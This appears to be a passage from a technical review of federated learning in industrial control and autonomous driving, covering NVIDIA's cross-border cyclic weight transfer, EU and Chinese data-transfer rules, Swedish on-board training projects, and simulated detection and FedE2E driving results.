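If a detector can isolate equipment by itself, each false alarm disconnects part of the plant. At 864 false alarms a day, that would happen every 100 seconds on average. Disconnecting the controller of a cooling-water pump is more serious than disconnecting an office laptop, because the pump could stop or stay stuck at its last setting while the operators can't see the temperature. Lamberts and colleagues warn that blocking suspicious traffic in an industrial network may do more harm than the suspected attack.

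A missed attack can be just as serious whether the plant relies on an operator or on automatic isolation, which is faster only if the detector flags the attack. The attacker may have time to overfill a tank or overheat a reactor while the screens show normal values. Plants that share a model may also all miss the same attack, including one that a malicious client has trained the model not to flag.

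Government guidance favours keeping people involved. In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Its web version lists models drifting over time and safety processes being bypassed among the risks. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance also stresses human decisions and failsafe mechanisms.

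A plant could still allow automatic isolation where losing a connection is harmless. For example, a detector might cut a supplier's remote maintenance link but only raise an alert about traffic between a controller and its pump. The zones that IEC 62443 requires would help engineers decide which links the detector may cut. Before giving it control of any link, they could disconnect that link and check that the process keeps running safely.

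## NVIDIA's training of driving models across borders

NVIDIA, the American chip company, also develops software for self-driving cars and trains parts of it with federated learning. It uses its own recordings, which the law may prevent it from bringing together in one country. Most of the studies described so far instead divided a public dataset among simulated clients.

The main account is NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*, dated 24 October 2024 in the company's list of articles, *Federated Learning*. That list runs to September 2026 and includes nothing newer on vehicles. For its annual event on federated learning, NVIDIA (2025) scheduled vehicle talks only by other organisations, and its 2026 programme has no talk on driving models. NVIDIA's undated staff profile *Allen Shen* describes the training method as a standard for releasing driving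 models at the company. This suggests the system outlasted its trial, but the technical details date from 2024.

### Two clients and a server in Japan

The federation has two clients, which run on different training systems, and a server on Amazon's public cloud in Japan. A second server, in Hong Kong, is for development and testing. The article refers to data from several countries, while the programme of an earlier event (NVIDIA, 2024) mentions only China and the United States.

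All the training takes place in data centres rather than in the cars, so the recordings have already left the cars when training begins. The system keeps the recordings inside a country but does not prevent the company from accessing them.

Many teams at NVIDIA depend on its existing training software, so the engineers did not rebuild it. That software trains a model as usual, then passes the parameters to FLARE, NVIDIA's open-source program for federated learning. Data scientists start and monitor the training on a web page.

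The models are components of a driving system. One finds traffic lights, signs and road markings, another uses radar to predict obstacles, and a third tracks objects and predicts their movement. Others identify the car's path, detect barriers in car parks, or recognise whether another vehicle's lights are on or its doors are open.

### How cyclic weight transfer works

NVIDIA uses cyclic weight transfer, in which the model passes from one client to the next, rather than FedAvg. *Rethinking Architecture Design for Tackling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2021) defines both methods, and the table compares them for two clients.

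| Stage of a round | FedAvg | Cyclic weight transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the model | The server sends the same model to both clients | The first client receives the model |
| Training | Both clients train at the same time | The first client trains, then the second continues from its result |
| Combining the results | The server averages the two models | Nobody averages, and the second client's result is the new global model |
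| Next round | Both clients start from the average | The model returns to the first client |

Clients can pass the model on directly or through a server, as *Federated Learning for Commercial Image Sources* (2025) explains for a similar method. NVIDIA uses a server that accepts updates from only one client at a time. The company says this prevents "gradient conflicts", which arise when two clients' data push the same parameter in opposite directions. But under cyclic transfer, the clients' data still push the parameter in opposite directions, one after the other.

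A model with one parameter shows the consequence. Suppose the best value is $a$ for the first client and $b$ for the second, and each visit moves the parameter a fraction $\rho$ of the way to that client's best value. After many rounds, the model leaves the second client with the value

$$w = \frac{(1-\rho)\,a + b}{2-\rho}.$$

Let $a$ be 0 for the United States and $b$ be 10 for China. With long visits ($\rho = 0.8$), the parameter is 8.3 whenever the model leaves China and 1.7 whenever it leaves the United States. More rounds don't change these values, so the released model depends heavily on where training stops. With short visits ($\rho = 0.1$), the values are 5.3 and 4.7. FedAvg would settle at 5 in both cases if the clients had equal amounts of data.

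Real networks have a similar problem. *Cyclical Weight Consolidation* (2024) describes models that repeatedly get better at the site they have just visited and worse at earlier ones. A sign detector that finished its training in China might therefore miss more American signs. Shorter visits reduce the effect but require more transfers. The paper proposes keeping a running estimate of which weights matter most at each site. NVIDIA does not report how long its visits last, which client comes last or whether it does anything to prevent forgetting.

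### Why it suits a few large clients

NVIDIA contrasts its few clients, which each have massive amounts of data, with federations of many phones or hospitals that each have little. In the one-parameter example, one cyclic round makes as much progress as two rounds of FedAvg because the second client builds on the first client's work. A cyclic round takes twice as long as a FedAvg round, so the total time is the same. But the clients do half as much training, which is useful when their datasets are enormous. A client waiting for its turn can also train other models.

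The method would be too slow for a large fleet. If each visit took a day, one round through 1,000 cars would take almost three years, whereas under FedAvg all the cars could train on the same day.

Large datasets are another reason to send a model instead of recordings. One of NVIDIA's models was originally 200 megabytes, so sending it 5,000 times would transfer one terabyte. By the lower estimate given earlier, one car records about that much in a day.

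Secure aggregation cannot hide each client's result, because the server receives the results separately. With only two clients, averaging would give little extra protection, because either client could subtract its own contribution from the average and work out the other's.

### Failures during training

Training sessions lasted days or weeks. Some jobs stopped at a client for no apparent reason, and the server waited indefinitely for a result. The engineers eventually traced the failures to network outages of 5 to 10 minutes. They added a way to resume training after an outage, and NVIDIA reports no unexplained failures since then.

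Cyclic transfer is particularly sensitive to such a fault because each client must wait for the previous one to finish. A FedAvg server could continue without the missing client, but in a federation of two it would be training on only one client's data.

The 200-megabyte model also became much larger in transit because the software converted it from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, to another format and back, which undid the compression of its weights. The engineers removed the unnecessary conversions. The network was still slow when several jobs ran at once, and the company was looking for ways to send less data.

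The work was also delayed because an outside company managed the private cloud that held the training data, and every change to its configuration needed several approvals. NVIDIA therefore put the server on a public cloud. The client's traffic reached it through an intermediate cloud, on the port that secure websites use.

### What the results leave out

By October 2024 the training system had been in production for over a year, and the number of data scientists using it had grown from two to about 30. NVIDIA had trained and released a dozen models with it, and reports that most were at least as good as locally trained ones. The company does not say whether the released models were running in customers' cars.

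If "most" means more than half, as many as five of the 12 models could have been worse than their local versions. The company gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell how large the gains or losses were. It also does not say which country's roads it used for testing, and a local model can look poor simply because the test includes another client's data, as in Hegiste's experiments with USB ports.

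The article gives only one example of an improvement. A local model in the United States recognised a road sign only as a whole, while the federated model also read the numbers 80 and 12 on it. This could be a benefit of sharing, but the American training data may have had no labels for the numbers, in which case labelling them might have worked just as well.

NVIDIA does not give results for each country, which would show whether the last client visited had too much influence. It also gives no comparison with centralised training. Data laws may prevent it from pooling Chinese and American recordings, but it could split the American recordings between two clients and use them to compare cyclic, averaged and centralised training.

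NVIDIA acknowledges that a global model may not do much better overall, but argues that it can handle rare situations better. That is a plausible reason to combine countries' data. Testing this claim would require counting misses on a separate set of rare scenes before and after federated training. The article has no such results and does not connect any of the models to a safety case or a vehicle approval.

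### Does one global model need fewer approvals?

NVIDIA's other argument for a global model is that separate models for each country would multiply the approvals, and so the costs and delays. It adds that the global model must perform at least as well as the national ones. Without results by country, nobody outside the company can check whether it does.

The argument is strongest among countries that apply the same UN regulations and accept each other's approvals. It is weaker for the United States and China, the two countries NVIDIA names, because a shared model would have to satisfy American self-certification and China's mandatory standards separately. The company could reuse some evidence, such as timing tests on the same chip, but would still have to test the model on each country's signs and roads.

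A shared model can also require more testing after release. Suppose a company sells cars in ten countries and each year finds one fault specific to each country. With national models, it retests each corrected model in one country, for a total of ten tests. With a global model, each correction changes the software in all ten countries, so ten separate updates need 100 tests. The company could combine the corrections into one annual update and return to ten tests, but some drivers would wait months for a fix.

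The best choice probably depends on the task. An open car door looks much the same in every country, so one model may be enough to recognise it. Road signs vary more, so personalised federated learning might suit them better, but it would bring back some of the separate testing that NVIDIA wants to avoid.

### Can a model be personal data in Europe?

NVIDIA says that federated learning ensures compliance with local rules, and names the GDPR and China's Personal Information Protection Law among those that limit data transfers. None of its known clients are in Europe, but a European one would raise two questions. The first is whether the company may train on the recordings at all, because the GDPR requires a legal basis for using footage of recognisable people even if the footage never leaves the data centre.

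The second question is whether the weights are personal data too. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, addressed this in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. To count as anonymous, a model must pass a two-part test:

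- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model must be insignificant
- the likelihood of obtaining such data by querying the model, even by accident, must also be insignificant.

The test covers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and it applies to every person in the training data. A low average amount of storage per image is therefore not enough to pass. A 200-megabyte model trained on ten million images would have an average of only 20 bytes for each, too little to store them all, but it might still retain something from a few unusual ones.

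A driving model has the advantage of outputting the positions of signs and obstacles rather than pictures of people. The EDPB also accepts that regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can access than of a public one. But that argument is weaker once the model is installed in cars, where someone with access to the hardware might copy it.

Regulators can ask for records of how the company limited personal data, what privacy techniques it used and how the model withstood known attacks. Test results are evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If the records do not support a claim of anonymity, the regulator can find that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A carmaker that installs another company's model containing personal data should also check that the developer did not obtain or use the data unlawfully.

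Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* in 2025. It credits federated learning with reducing the amount of personal data that organisations share, but warns against assuming that either the updates or the finished model are anonymous. Updates need their own assessment because they can reveal more than the finished model, for example if an attacker reconstructs training data from them.

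If the weights count as personal data, sending them abroad falls under the GDPR's transfer rules, just as sending recordings would. Transfers to a server in Japan would be relatively easy to justify because the EU recognises Japan's data protection as adequate. The EU has not recognised China's, so passing the weights to a client there would normally require further safeguards, such as a contract with approved terms.

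Regulators in different countries may reach different conclusions. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the lawyer Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the EDPB's opinion.

### China's rules on vehicle data

Chinese law restricts exports of personal information and "important data", a category concerned mainly with national security and the public interest, so a street recording could be restricted even if no one in it is recognisable. When NVIDIA built its system, the rules for cars defined some types of important data very broadly. According to *行稳致远*, a Chinese law firm's analysis (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), companies struggled to export even low-risk data for which they had a good business reason.

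In January 2026, eight Chinese government departments issued more detailed guidelines that list 51 types of important data in 27 categories (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils new auto data transfer rules*). The guidelines took effect on 1 July (Mondaq, *China’s 2026 Automotive Data Cross-Border Transfer Guidelines*).

According to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*, a company needs a government security assessment to export any important data, the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. Images and laser scans that contain mapping data need a separate approval first.

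Federated learning avoids these steps for recordings that stay in China, as long as nobody abroad can open them. The guidelines treat remote access as an export, so the rules could apply if an engineer in the United States viewed a Chinese street scene to find out why a model had failed. To avoid this, engineers in China would have to examine the recordings.

The guidelines' definition of an export does not mention model weights, so a company needs to establish whether the authorities would treat weights trained on restricted data as restricted too. One exemption covers foreign data that a company brings into China for processing and then sends out again, but only if no Chinese personal information or important data is added during processing. If weights count as data, that condition would be hard to meet with cyclic transfer, because the model is sent to China to be trained on Chinese recordings.

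Weights that are not restricted as data might still be restricted as technology. 段 and colleagues note that the guidelines are also linked to China's controls on technology exports. NVIDIA's article does not say whether any regulator has approved its transfers of weights.

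## Training on board cars

NVIDIA's data centres trained on recordings that had already left the cars. If the cars did the training themselves, the recordings could stay on board, and a carmaker could learn from its customers' cars as well as its own test fleet. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, describes sold cars as an untapped source of data for Zenseact, Volvo Cars' driving-software company. The obstacles to collecting this data are the privacy of drivers and passers-by and the bandwidth needed to move so much of it.

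### The Swedish projects

Zenseact, Volvo Cars and AI Sweden began a project called Federated Fleet Learning in January 2023, with about 5.5 million kronor from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. Vinnova's *Federated Fleet Learning* describes cars that train models on their own computers and send the improvements to a server or to each other. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning* gives the more practical aim of making the technology ready for use in vehicles. The partners also wanted to work out how much computing power and storage the next generation of cars would need.

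Two later projects continue the work with RISE, Sweden's state research institute. The plans come from Vinnova's *DREAM* and Vinnova's *DART2*.

| Project | Period | Partners | Planned setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Fleet Learning | January 2023 to mid-2026 | Zenseact, Volvo Cars, AI Sweden | Training in vehicles as the eventual goal |
| DREAM | September 2025 to August 2027 | RISE, Zenseact, AI Sweden, Scaleout | A testbed, then real-world validation |
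| DART2 | June 2026 to June 2027 | RISE, Zenseact, NVIDIA | Cross-silo training with NVIDIA's FLARE software |

None of these project descriptions reports any training in cars on the road. DREAM comes closest. According to RISE's *DREAM*, its partners plan to collect a large dataset with a fleet of sensor-equipped vehicles, but those vehicles would add their data to a shared dataset instead of keeping it on board. DART2 is closer to training between organisations.

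The research has relied heavily on stored recordings, especially the Zenseact Open Dataset. Zenseact's vehicles collected it over two years in 14 European countries, according to Flower's *Federated Fleet Learning*. For some experiments with outside partners, Zenseact could not share driving data, so it used video of seabirds nesting on a Baltic island. AI Sweden's *Bird footage to speed up R&D in autonomous vehicles* adds that Zenseact faces regulatory hurdles even when it moves raw data or untrained models across borders within the company.

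RISE and Zenseact have also published a joint research paper. According to RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards*, the paper explores how cars can train camera-based detectors together without sending images to a data centre, and how to transfer knowledge from one generation of cars to the next.

### Images without labels

Training an object detector normally requires images in which people have drawn a box around every car and pedestrian. A customer's car records plenty of images, but nobody on board draws the boxes. Sending the images elsewhere for annotation would defeat the purpose of keeping them in the car. Zenseact told AI Sweden, "We need a way to annotate data at the edge."

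Some labels can be taken from the recording itself, without human annotation. To train a model that predicts the car's path, for example, the car can compare the prediction with where the driver went a few seconds later. Ghafir and Viala Bellander used this approach, called imitation learning, in a master's thesis at Zenseact that helped inspire Federated Fleet Learning. AI Sweden's *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data* reports that the results were promising but gives no figures. The driver's path is an imperfect label because it records what one person did, which may not have been safe.

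No such record exists for the outline of a road or a pedestrian. Ghafir and Viala Bellander used semi-supervised learning to mark the road in images. This method combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones. In a common version, an existing model labels the new images, and training uses only the labels to which it assigns high confidence.

Even with the confidence threshold, the old model can pass on its mistakes, because training may still treat a pedestrian detected with confidence below the threshold as empty road. Averaging across cars does not correct this when thousands of them run the same model and miss the same people. Leaving uncertain parts of the image out of training would be safer, but the model would learn nothing from them.

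A car can sometimes label its recordings better by working back from later frames. If the detector recognises a pedestrian only at 20 metres, the car can track that person backwards through the recording and label the earlier frames, taken at 60 metres. This gives the model difficult examples with reliable labels, but it does not help with people the detector never recognises.

### Learning without labels, and moving to a new model

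Self-supervised learning creates a training task from the images themselves. A car's computer might hide part of an image and train a network to fill it in, which teaches the network about shapes and textures without labels. The network still cannot identify which shapes are pedestrians, so engineers need a smaller labelled dataset to turn it into a detector.

A patent, *System and Method for Federated Learning of Self-Supervised Networks*, sets out how this could fit into a federation.

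1. The cars train a self-supervised network on their own images, and a server combines their parameters.
2. The developer fine-tunes the combined network for a driving task.
3. The fine-tuned network acts as a teacher for the model that will run in the car. This step can take place centrally or in the cars, which then return the new model's parameters.

The last step is called distillation. The teacher processes an image $x_i$ and produces an output $t(x_i)$, such as 70% pedestrian and 30% cyclist. Training then adjusts the new model, the student, so that its output $s(x_i)$ comes close to the teacher's. A simple version minimises

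$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert s(x_i)-t(x_i)\rVert^2$$

over $m$ images, none of which needs a human label. The two models can have completely different structures, because only their outputs have to match.

Distillation is useful when a carmaker changes its hardware, because FedAvg cannot average a small network in an old car with a larger one in a new car. Their parameters do not correspond. RISE's *Knowledge transfer and federated learning for heterogeneous object detection models*, an advertisement for a thesis project within DREAM, describes the alternative as building a new model from scratch and collecting new data for every vehicle platform. Distillation could avoid much of that work, but the student model also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the new car's camera has a different lens or position, the old model may make more mistakes on the new images than it did in the old car.

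Results from outside the Swedish projects suggest that distillation can combine models with a modest loss in performance. *FedS2R* (2025) used a single exchange with the server to distill several clients' models into one that labels the parts of a street scene. The clients trained on synthetic images, and the tests used real ones. The combined model scored about two percentage points below one trained on the pooled data. The score measures how much the predicted areas overlap the true ones, averaged over classes such as road, car and person.

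Distillation can also save bandwidth if clients exchange outputs instead of parameters. For a model that gives one four-byte score per image, the outputs for 10,000 shared images would total only 40 kilobytes. *FedADAS* (Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues, 2026) applied federated distillation to detecting drivers' yawns. It tested up to 115 clients with differing models and ran training on edge hardware, small computers that can sit close to a sensor. Detecting yawns is less urgent than detecting pedestrians, and an object detector's outputs are much larger because each image can contain dozens of boxes.

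### How well federated detectors performed in simulation

The most detailed test of federated object detection for cars assumes that the cars' images are already labelled. In *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Cherukuri, Sha and Huang divided three public datasets of labelled driving images among simulated cars and trained three versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors.

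The table shows the mean average precision (mAP) of YOLOv8 in per cent. FedProx is a variant of FedAvg that adds a penalty, $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2$, to keep each car's parameters $w$ close to the global ones $w_t$.

| Dataset | Simulated cars | Centralised | FedAvg | FedProx | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 4 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 82.0 |
| BDD100K | 8 | 61.4 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 45.7 |
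| nuScenes | 4 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 41.8 |

FedAvg scored higher than centralised training on every dataset, but it also had three times as much training. The centralised model trained for 10 epochs, or complete passes through the data, while the federated cars trained for 10 rounds of three epochs each. On BDD100K, FedAvg led by only 0.1 points, and a centralised model trained for 30 epochs might well have beaten it.

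The same problem affects the paper's test of Deformable DETR, a detector with a different design that needed more memory. The federated version scored 74.7% on KITTI, against 68.1% for the centralised one, but it was trained for 90 epochs rather than 50. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), a study of drones, compared centralised, federated and single-drone training under a common protocol. Federated training came close to centralised training and beat single-drone training, which is a more believable result.

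The simulated cars' data were also less varied than Cherukuri and colleagues suggest. They describe the data as non-IID, with object classes spread unevenly, but their counts show that the cars differed mainly in how much data they had. In BDD100K, the car with the most data had 13 labelled pedestrians for every 100 labelled cars, and the one with the least had 12. A real fleet would include cars that rarely leave the motorway and others that spend all day in city centres.

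The largest gap in the table is between synchronous and asynchronous training. On BDD100K, YOLOv8 scored 61.5% with FedAvg but 45.7% when the server added updates as they arrived. Cherukuri and colleagues explain that the faster clients dominated the global model. If the server averages the global model equally with each model it receives, a slow car's model makes up half of the global model when it arrives, but only a sixteenth after three more updates from a faster car.

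Some of the gap may reflect less training, because the researchers limited the asynchronous method to ten updates. If each update came from one car, the server received ten trained models, compared with 80 under FedAvg, which used eight cars over ten rounds. The simulation also left out bandwidth and transmission delays, which are the main reasons to train asynchronously. The result suggests that uneven participation is a risk, but it does not reliably measure how much performance a real fleet would lose by training asynchronously.

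### Memory, power and computing time

All of this training ran on an NVIDIA H100 NVL, a data-centre processor, which simulated one car at a time. The table shows the resources needed to train YOLOv8 with FedAvg. The times are for ten rounds at the client with the most data.

| Image width and height, in pixels | Images processed together | Memory | mAP on BDD100K | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
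| 320 | 32 | 7.5 GB | 41.2% | 8 minutes |
| 640 | 32 | 23.0 GB | 61.5% | 16 minutes |
| 960 | 32 | 49.7 GB | 66.7% | 29 minutes |
| 960 | 4 | 8.1 GB | 62.9% | 41 minutes |

The model's parameters take up less than 0.3 GB. Most of the memory holds intermediate results for each image, which are used to calculate how to change the parameters. The last row is the most useful for carmakers because it shows that a car with little memory can keep its images sharp if it processes fewer at once. Compared with shrinking the images to 320 pixels, this added more than 21 points of mAP for about the same memory, but training took five times as long.

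Training YOLOv8 on an H100 drew up to 375 watts. At that power, 16 minutes of training uses about 0.1 kilowatt-hours, enough to move an electric car roughly half a kilometre. A car can spare that much energy, though its own computer would probably take much longer than an H100. Removing the heat and finding a processor with enough spare capacity are harder. While the car is moving, its computer also has to run the detector, plan a route and control the vehicle. Training while the car is parked and charging would avoid that conflict.

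The paper's response times come from the same processor. YOLOv8 took 0.5 to 2.6 milliseconds per image, depending on the dataset and image size. These figures don't show whether a car's own computer could respond in time.

Cars could also save computing time by training only on unusual images. *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, converts each video frame into a list of numbers $z$ and measures how far it lies from typical frames:

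$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-m)}.$$

$m$ is the average of the reference frames, which initially showed daytime city streets, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary. Frames with a high $d$, such as those of a snowy road at night, are worth keeping. In tests on the Zenseact Open Dataset, some with four federated clients, choosing frames this way improved detection only modestly over choosing the same share at random. The filter also drifted as training went on, so a car would need a firm limit on how many frames it accepts.

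Training mostly on new conditions can make a model forget old ones. This problem is most serious for small models that learn continuously, and AI Sweden has another project on it.

### Cars that drop out

Cars lose their connection in tunnels and garages, and their owners switch them off. Cherukuri and colleagues simulated this by leaving clients out of training. On KITTI, the final mAP stayed between 86.8% and 87.5% whichever of the four clients was missing.

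The results on BDD100K are harder to interpret.

| Missing clients | Share of all labelled cars | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 50% | 58.6% |
| Clients 1 and 2 | 75% | 47.8% |
| Clients 3 and 4 | 19% | 52.8% |
| Clients 5 and 6 | 5% | 56.8% |
| Clients 7 and 8 | 2% | 59.1% |

Cherukuri and colleagues conclude that losing one client does little harm but losing two can do a lot. However, removing 19% of the data was much worse than removing 50%, which is odd because all the clients had a similar mixture of objects. The researchers did not repeat their runs, so the table may partly reflect chance or differences in how they ran the tests.

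In a real fleet, which cars are missing may matter more than how many. If cars in mountain villages have the worst reception, the model will be trained on less data from snowy roads. In *Sense4FL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a server that predicts each car's possible routes, the mix of objects along them and the chance that the car will upload its model in time. The server then selects cars whose combined data resemble those of the region as a whole. A longer drive can give a car more varied data but leave it less time to train and upload. The method improved detection in simulations, but it requires the server to estimate where each car is going, which weakens the case for federated learning as a way to protect drivers' privacy.

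### Night, rain and snow

Cherukuri and colleagues also tested training all the cars in the same conditions. A YOLOv8 model trained on daytime images scored 62.5% by day but 51.3% at night. One trained on nighttime images scored 54.2% at night and 48.6% by day.

Training on mixed weather did not solve the problem. In snow, a model trained on all weathers scored 57.9%, compared with 63.6% for one trained only on snow. In rain, the two approaches scored almost the same, at 59.1% and 59.0%. The amount of data differed between weather types, so these results do not isolate the effect of mixing, but they show why a carmaker should test a global model separately in each condition.

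Even those separate scores would not be enough to justify releasing a model. mAP is an average over object classes, so a model could get better at detecting traffic signs and worse at detecting pedestrians without its score changing. The paper does not report how many pedestrians each model missed, which is the figure that matters most for emergency braking.

### Sending models instead of recordings

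Bandwidth is the strongest practical argument for training on board. Cherukuri and colleagues report that a fast type of 5G may deliver only about 4 megabits per second to each vehicle. YOLOv8 has 68.16 million parameters, so at four bytes each, one copy is about 273 megabytes. Sending it would take

$$\frac{273 \times 10^6 \times 8}{4 \times 10^6} \approx 545 \text{ seconds},$$

or about nine minutes. Even 20 terabytes, the lower end of the paper's range for a day's sensor data, would take 463 days to send.

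The comparison is less one-sided in practice, because cars would compress their recordings before sending them. Ma and colleagues calculate that one high-definition camera produces 1,493 megabits per second before compression. Cherukuri and colleagues give 20 to 60 megabits per second for a car's camera, at least 25 times less. If all the sensor data shrank by a factor of 25, 20 terabytes would become 800 gigabytes.

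| What the car sends | Size | Time at 4 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, once | 273 MB | 9 minutes |
| YOLOv8, in each of ten rounds | 2.7 GB | 91 minutes |
| 1,000 selected images of one megabyte | 1 GB | 33 minutes |
| A day's sensor data, compressed 25 times | 800 GB | 18.5 days |
| A day's sensor data, uncompressed | 20 TB | 463 days |

Sending all the data is impractical even with compression, but sending 1,000 well-chosen images takes less time than ten rounds of federated training. The table also leaves out the time the car needs to download the global model in every round. People can label the images once they arrive. A carmaker that needs a few thousand examples of a rare hazard may therefore do better to upload them, where the law and the car's owner allow it.

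Federated training looks better when the useful data are spread across many ordinary journeys, or when the images cannot leave the car. Storing each parameter in two bytes would halve the upload, and a smaller detector would reduce it further. The version of YOLOv8 that Ma and colleagues used is about 52 megabytes in this format, so a car could send it in under two minutes. A parked car on a 50-megabit home connection could send even the 273-megabyte model in 44 seconds.

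## Driving and cooperating with federated models in closed-loop tests

Researchers tested the on-board detectors on stored images, but when a model steers, each error changes the input it receives next. A closed-loop test includes this effect, while an open-loop test only compares the model's outputs with a recording of a human driver.

### Steering error on recorded data

In *Real-time End-to-End Federated Learning*, Zhang, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2021) describe an early open-loop experiment in federated steering. They divided 40,000 frames from a recording of a 6-kilometre route in Los Angeles among four servers that stood in for cars. Each server trained a network to predict the human driver's steering wheel angle from the camera images, and they tested it on the last 30% of that server's frames.

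The table shows the root mean square error in degrees, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight.

| Training | Vehicle 1 (motorway, city) | Vehicle 2 (motorway, city) | Vehicle 3 (hill) | Vehicle 4 (hill, city) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous federated | 4.1 | 10.4 | 18.6 | 6.1 | 11.275 |
| FedAvg | 3.8 | 9.9 | 23.0 | 6.8 | 12.754 |
| Centralised | 6.4 | 10.1 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 13.183 |
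| Local | 6.4 | 16.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 16.954 |

Both federated methods clearly beat local training. The lead over centralised training is less certain, because FedAvg's four errors combine to about 13.1 rather than 12.754, which would put FedAvg almost level with centralised training. The asynchronous method took 669 seconds, compared with 5,983 for FedAvg. FedAvg had to wait in every round for Vehicle 2's server, which had no graphics processor.

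An overall error of 11.3 degrees could come from a model that drives well or from one that leaves its lane. Suppose the steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, so the front wheels are off by $\delta = 0.75$ degrees, or 0.013 radians. If the error is always to the left, a car with a wheelbase $L$ of 2.7 metres drifts sideways by about

$$y = \frac{\delta}{2L}\,s^2$$

after travelling a distance $s$. At 50 km/h that is 1.9 metres in two seconds, more than enough to leave a normal lane. If the error instead switches between left and right at every frame, 30 times a second, the car drifts by only about 3 centimetres. The root mean square error is the same in both cases.

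A recording hides the difference because the next image always shows the road from where the human drove. On a real road, the drifting car would encounter views missing from its training data and would probably steer even worse. *LaWanle* (2026) describes this build-up of errors as a general problem for models that copy human driving.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well a model's steering error on recorded data predicts its driving. They trained 45 models and tested them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between mean squared steering error and successful driving had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Of two models with similar errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model with the lowest error was the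 best driver in only 6 of 12 comparisons. The correlation's strength rose to 0.77 when the recorded data included images from side-facing cameras, which resemble what a car sees after it starts to go off course.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that federated training helps predict a driver's steering. They did not run a closed-loop test, so nobody knows whether any of the four models could have driven the route.

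### How FedE2E combines driving models

In the more recent *FedE2E*, Lian and López (2026) let federated models drive in the CARLA simulator, which generates each new image from wherever the model has steered the car. They used data from four CARLA towns, with 72,459 to 125,655 samples per town. Each sample contains images from a front and a rear camera, the car's speed, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the recorded steering, throttle and brake. The model uses the images, speed and command to compute steering and acceleration.

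FedE2E is for organisations that would hand over a finished model once but would not take part in repeated training. In the main test, three towns acted as clients and the fourth, Town12, supplied the server's data. Each client trained a model and uploaded it. The server then used the three models as teachers for a student, which became the global model. This is a form of distillation in which the student copies the teachers' internal features, the numbers a network computes for each part of a scene before producing its output.

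1. **Calibration.** Each teacher rescales its features using averages from its own town. The server runs its own images through the teacher and replaces those averages with new ones, leaving everything the teacher has learned unchanged.
2. **Alignment.** Two teachers may represent the same thing in different ways. With two features, one teacher might represent an obstacle as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 0.5), would match neither. The server rotates each teacher's features to match the student's as closely as possible, so that both teachers give something close to (1, 0).
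3. **Weighting.** For each part of the scene, the server gives more weight to teachers whose features agree with the others'. It then trains the student to match the weighted average.

The rotation $R_k$ for teacher $k$ is the one that minimises

$$\lVert X_k R_k - X_s \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_k^\top R_k = I,$$

where $X_k$ and $X_s$ are the teacher's and the student's features for the server's images. The condition allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so features that were far apart stay far apart.

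The weighting step uses agreement between teachers as a sign that they are right. If two of the three teachers agree and the third differs, the paper's settings reduce the third teacher's weight from 33% to about 20%. But the third teacher may be the only one whose town included the situation, and the student then learns more from the two that were not trained on it.

The server also needs a labelled dataset of its own, because the student is trained both to copy the teachers and to match the recorded driving actions in Town12's 94,111 samples. A carmaker with a test fleet would have such data, and since the recorded actions serve as labels, nobody would need to mark pedestrians by hand. A neutral organisation that only coordinates the federation might have no such data.

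### Results on 220 routes

Lian and López tested the models on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA that each present one difficult situation, such as merging or emergency braking. The routes last about 20 seconds each, according to *nuCarla* (2025). The main measure, the driving score, combines progress with penalties. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its ingredients, which give

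$$\text{driving score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \prod_k P_{i,k},$$

where $R_i$ is the fraction of route $i$ that the car completes and $P_{i,k}$ is a multiplier for each infraction. A car that finishes a route but has one collision with a multiplier of 0.6 scores 60 on it. A route counts as a success only if the car reaches the end without a safety-critical infraction.

The infraction figure in the table is the combined multiplier, so 1 means no penalties.

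| Model | Driving score | Routes driven successfully | Average share of route covered | Infraction figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, one round | 7.05 | 0% | 8.45% | 0.93 |
| FedE2E, one round | 55.85 | 24.70% | 71.51% | 0.78 |
| FedAvg, five rounds | 58.54 | 25.00% | 78.20% | 0.74 |
| FedE2E, five rounds | 60.35 | 26.97% | 79.52% | 0.75 |
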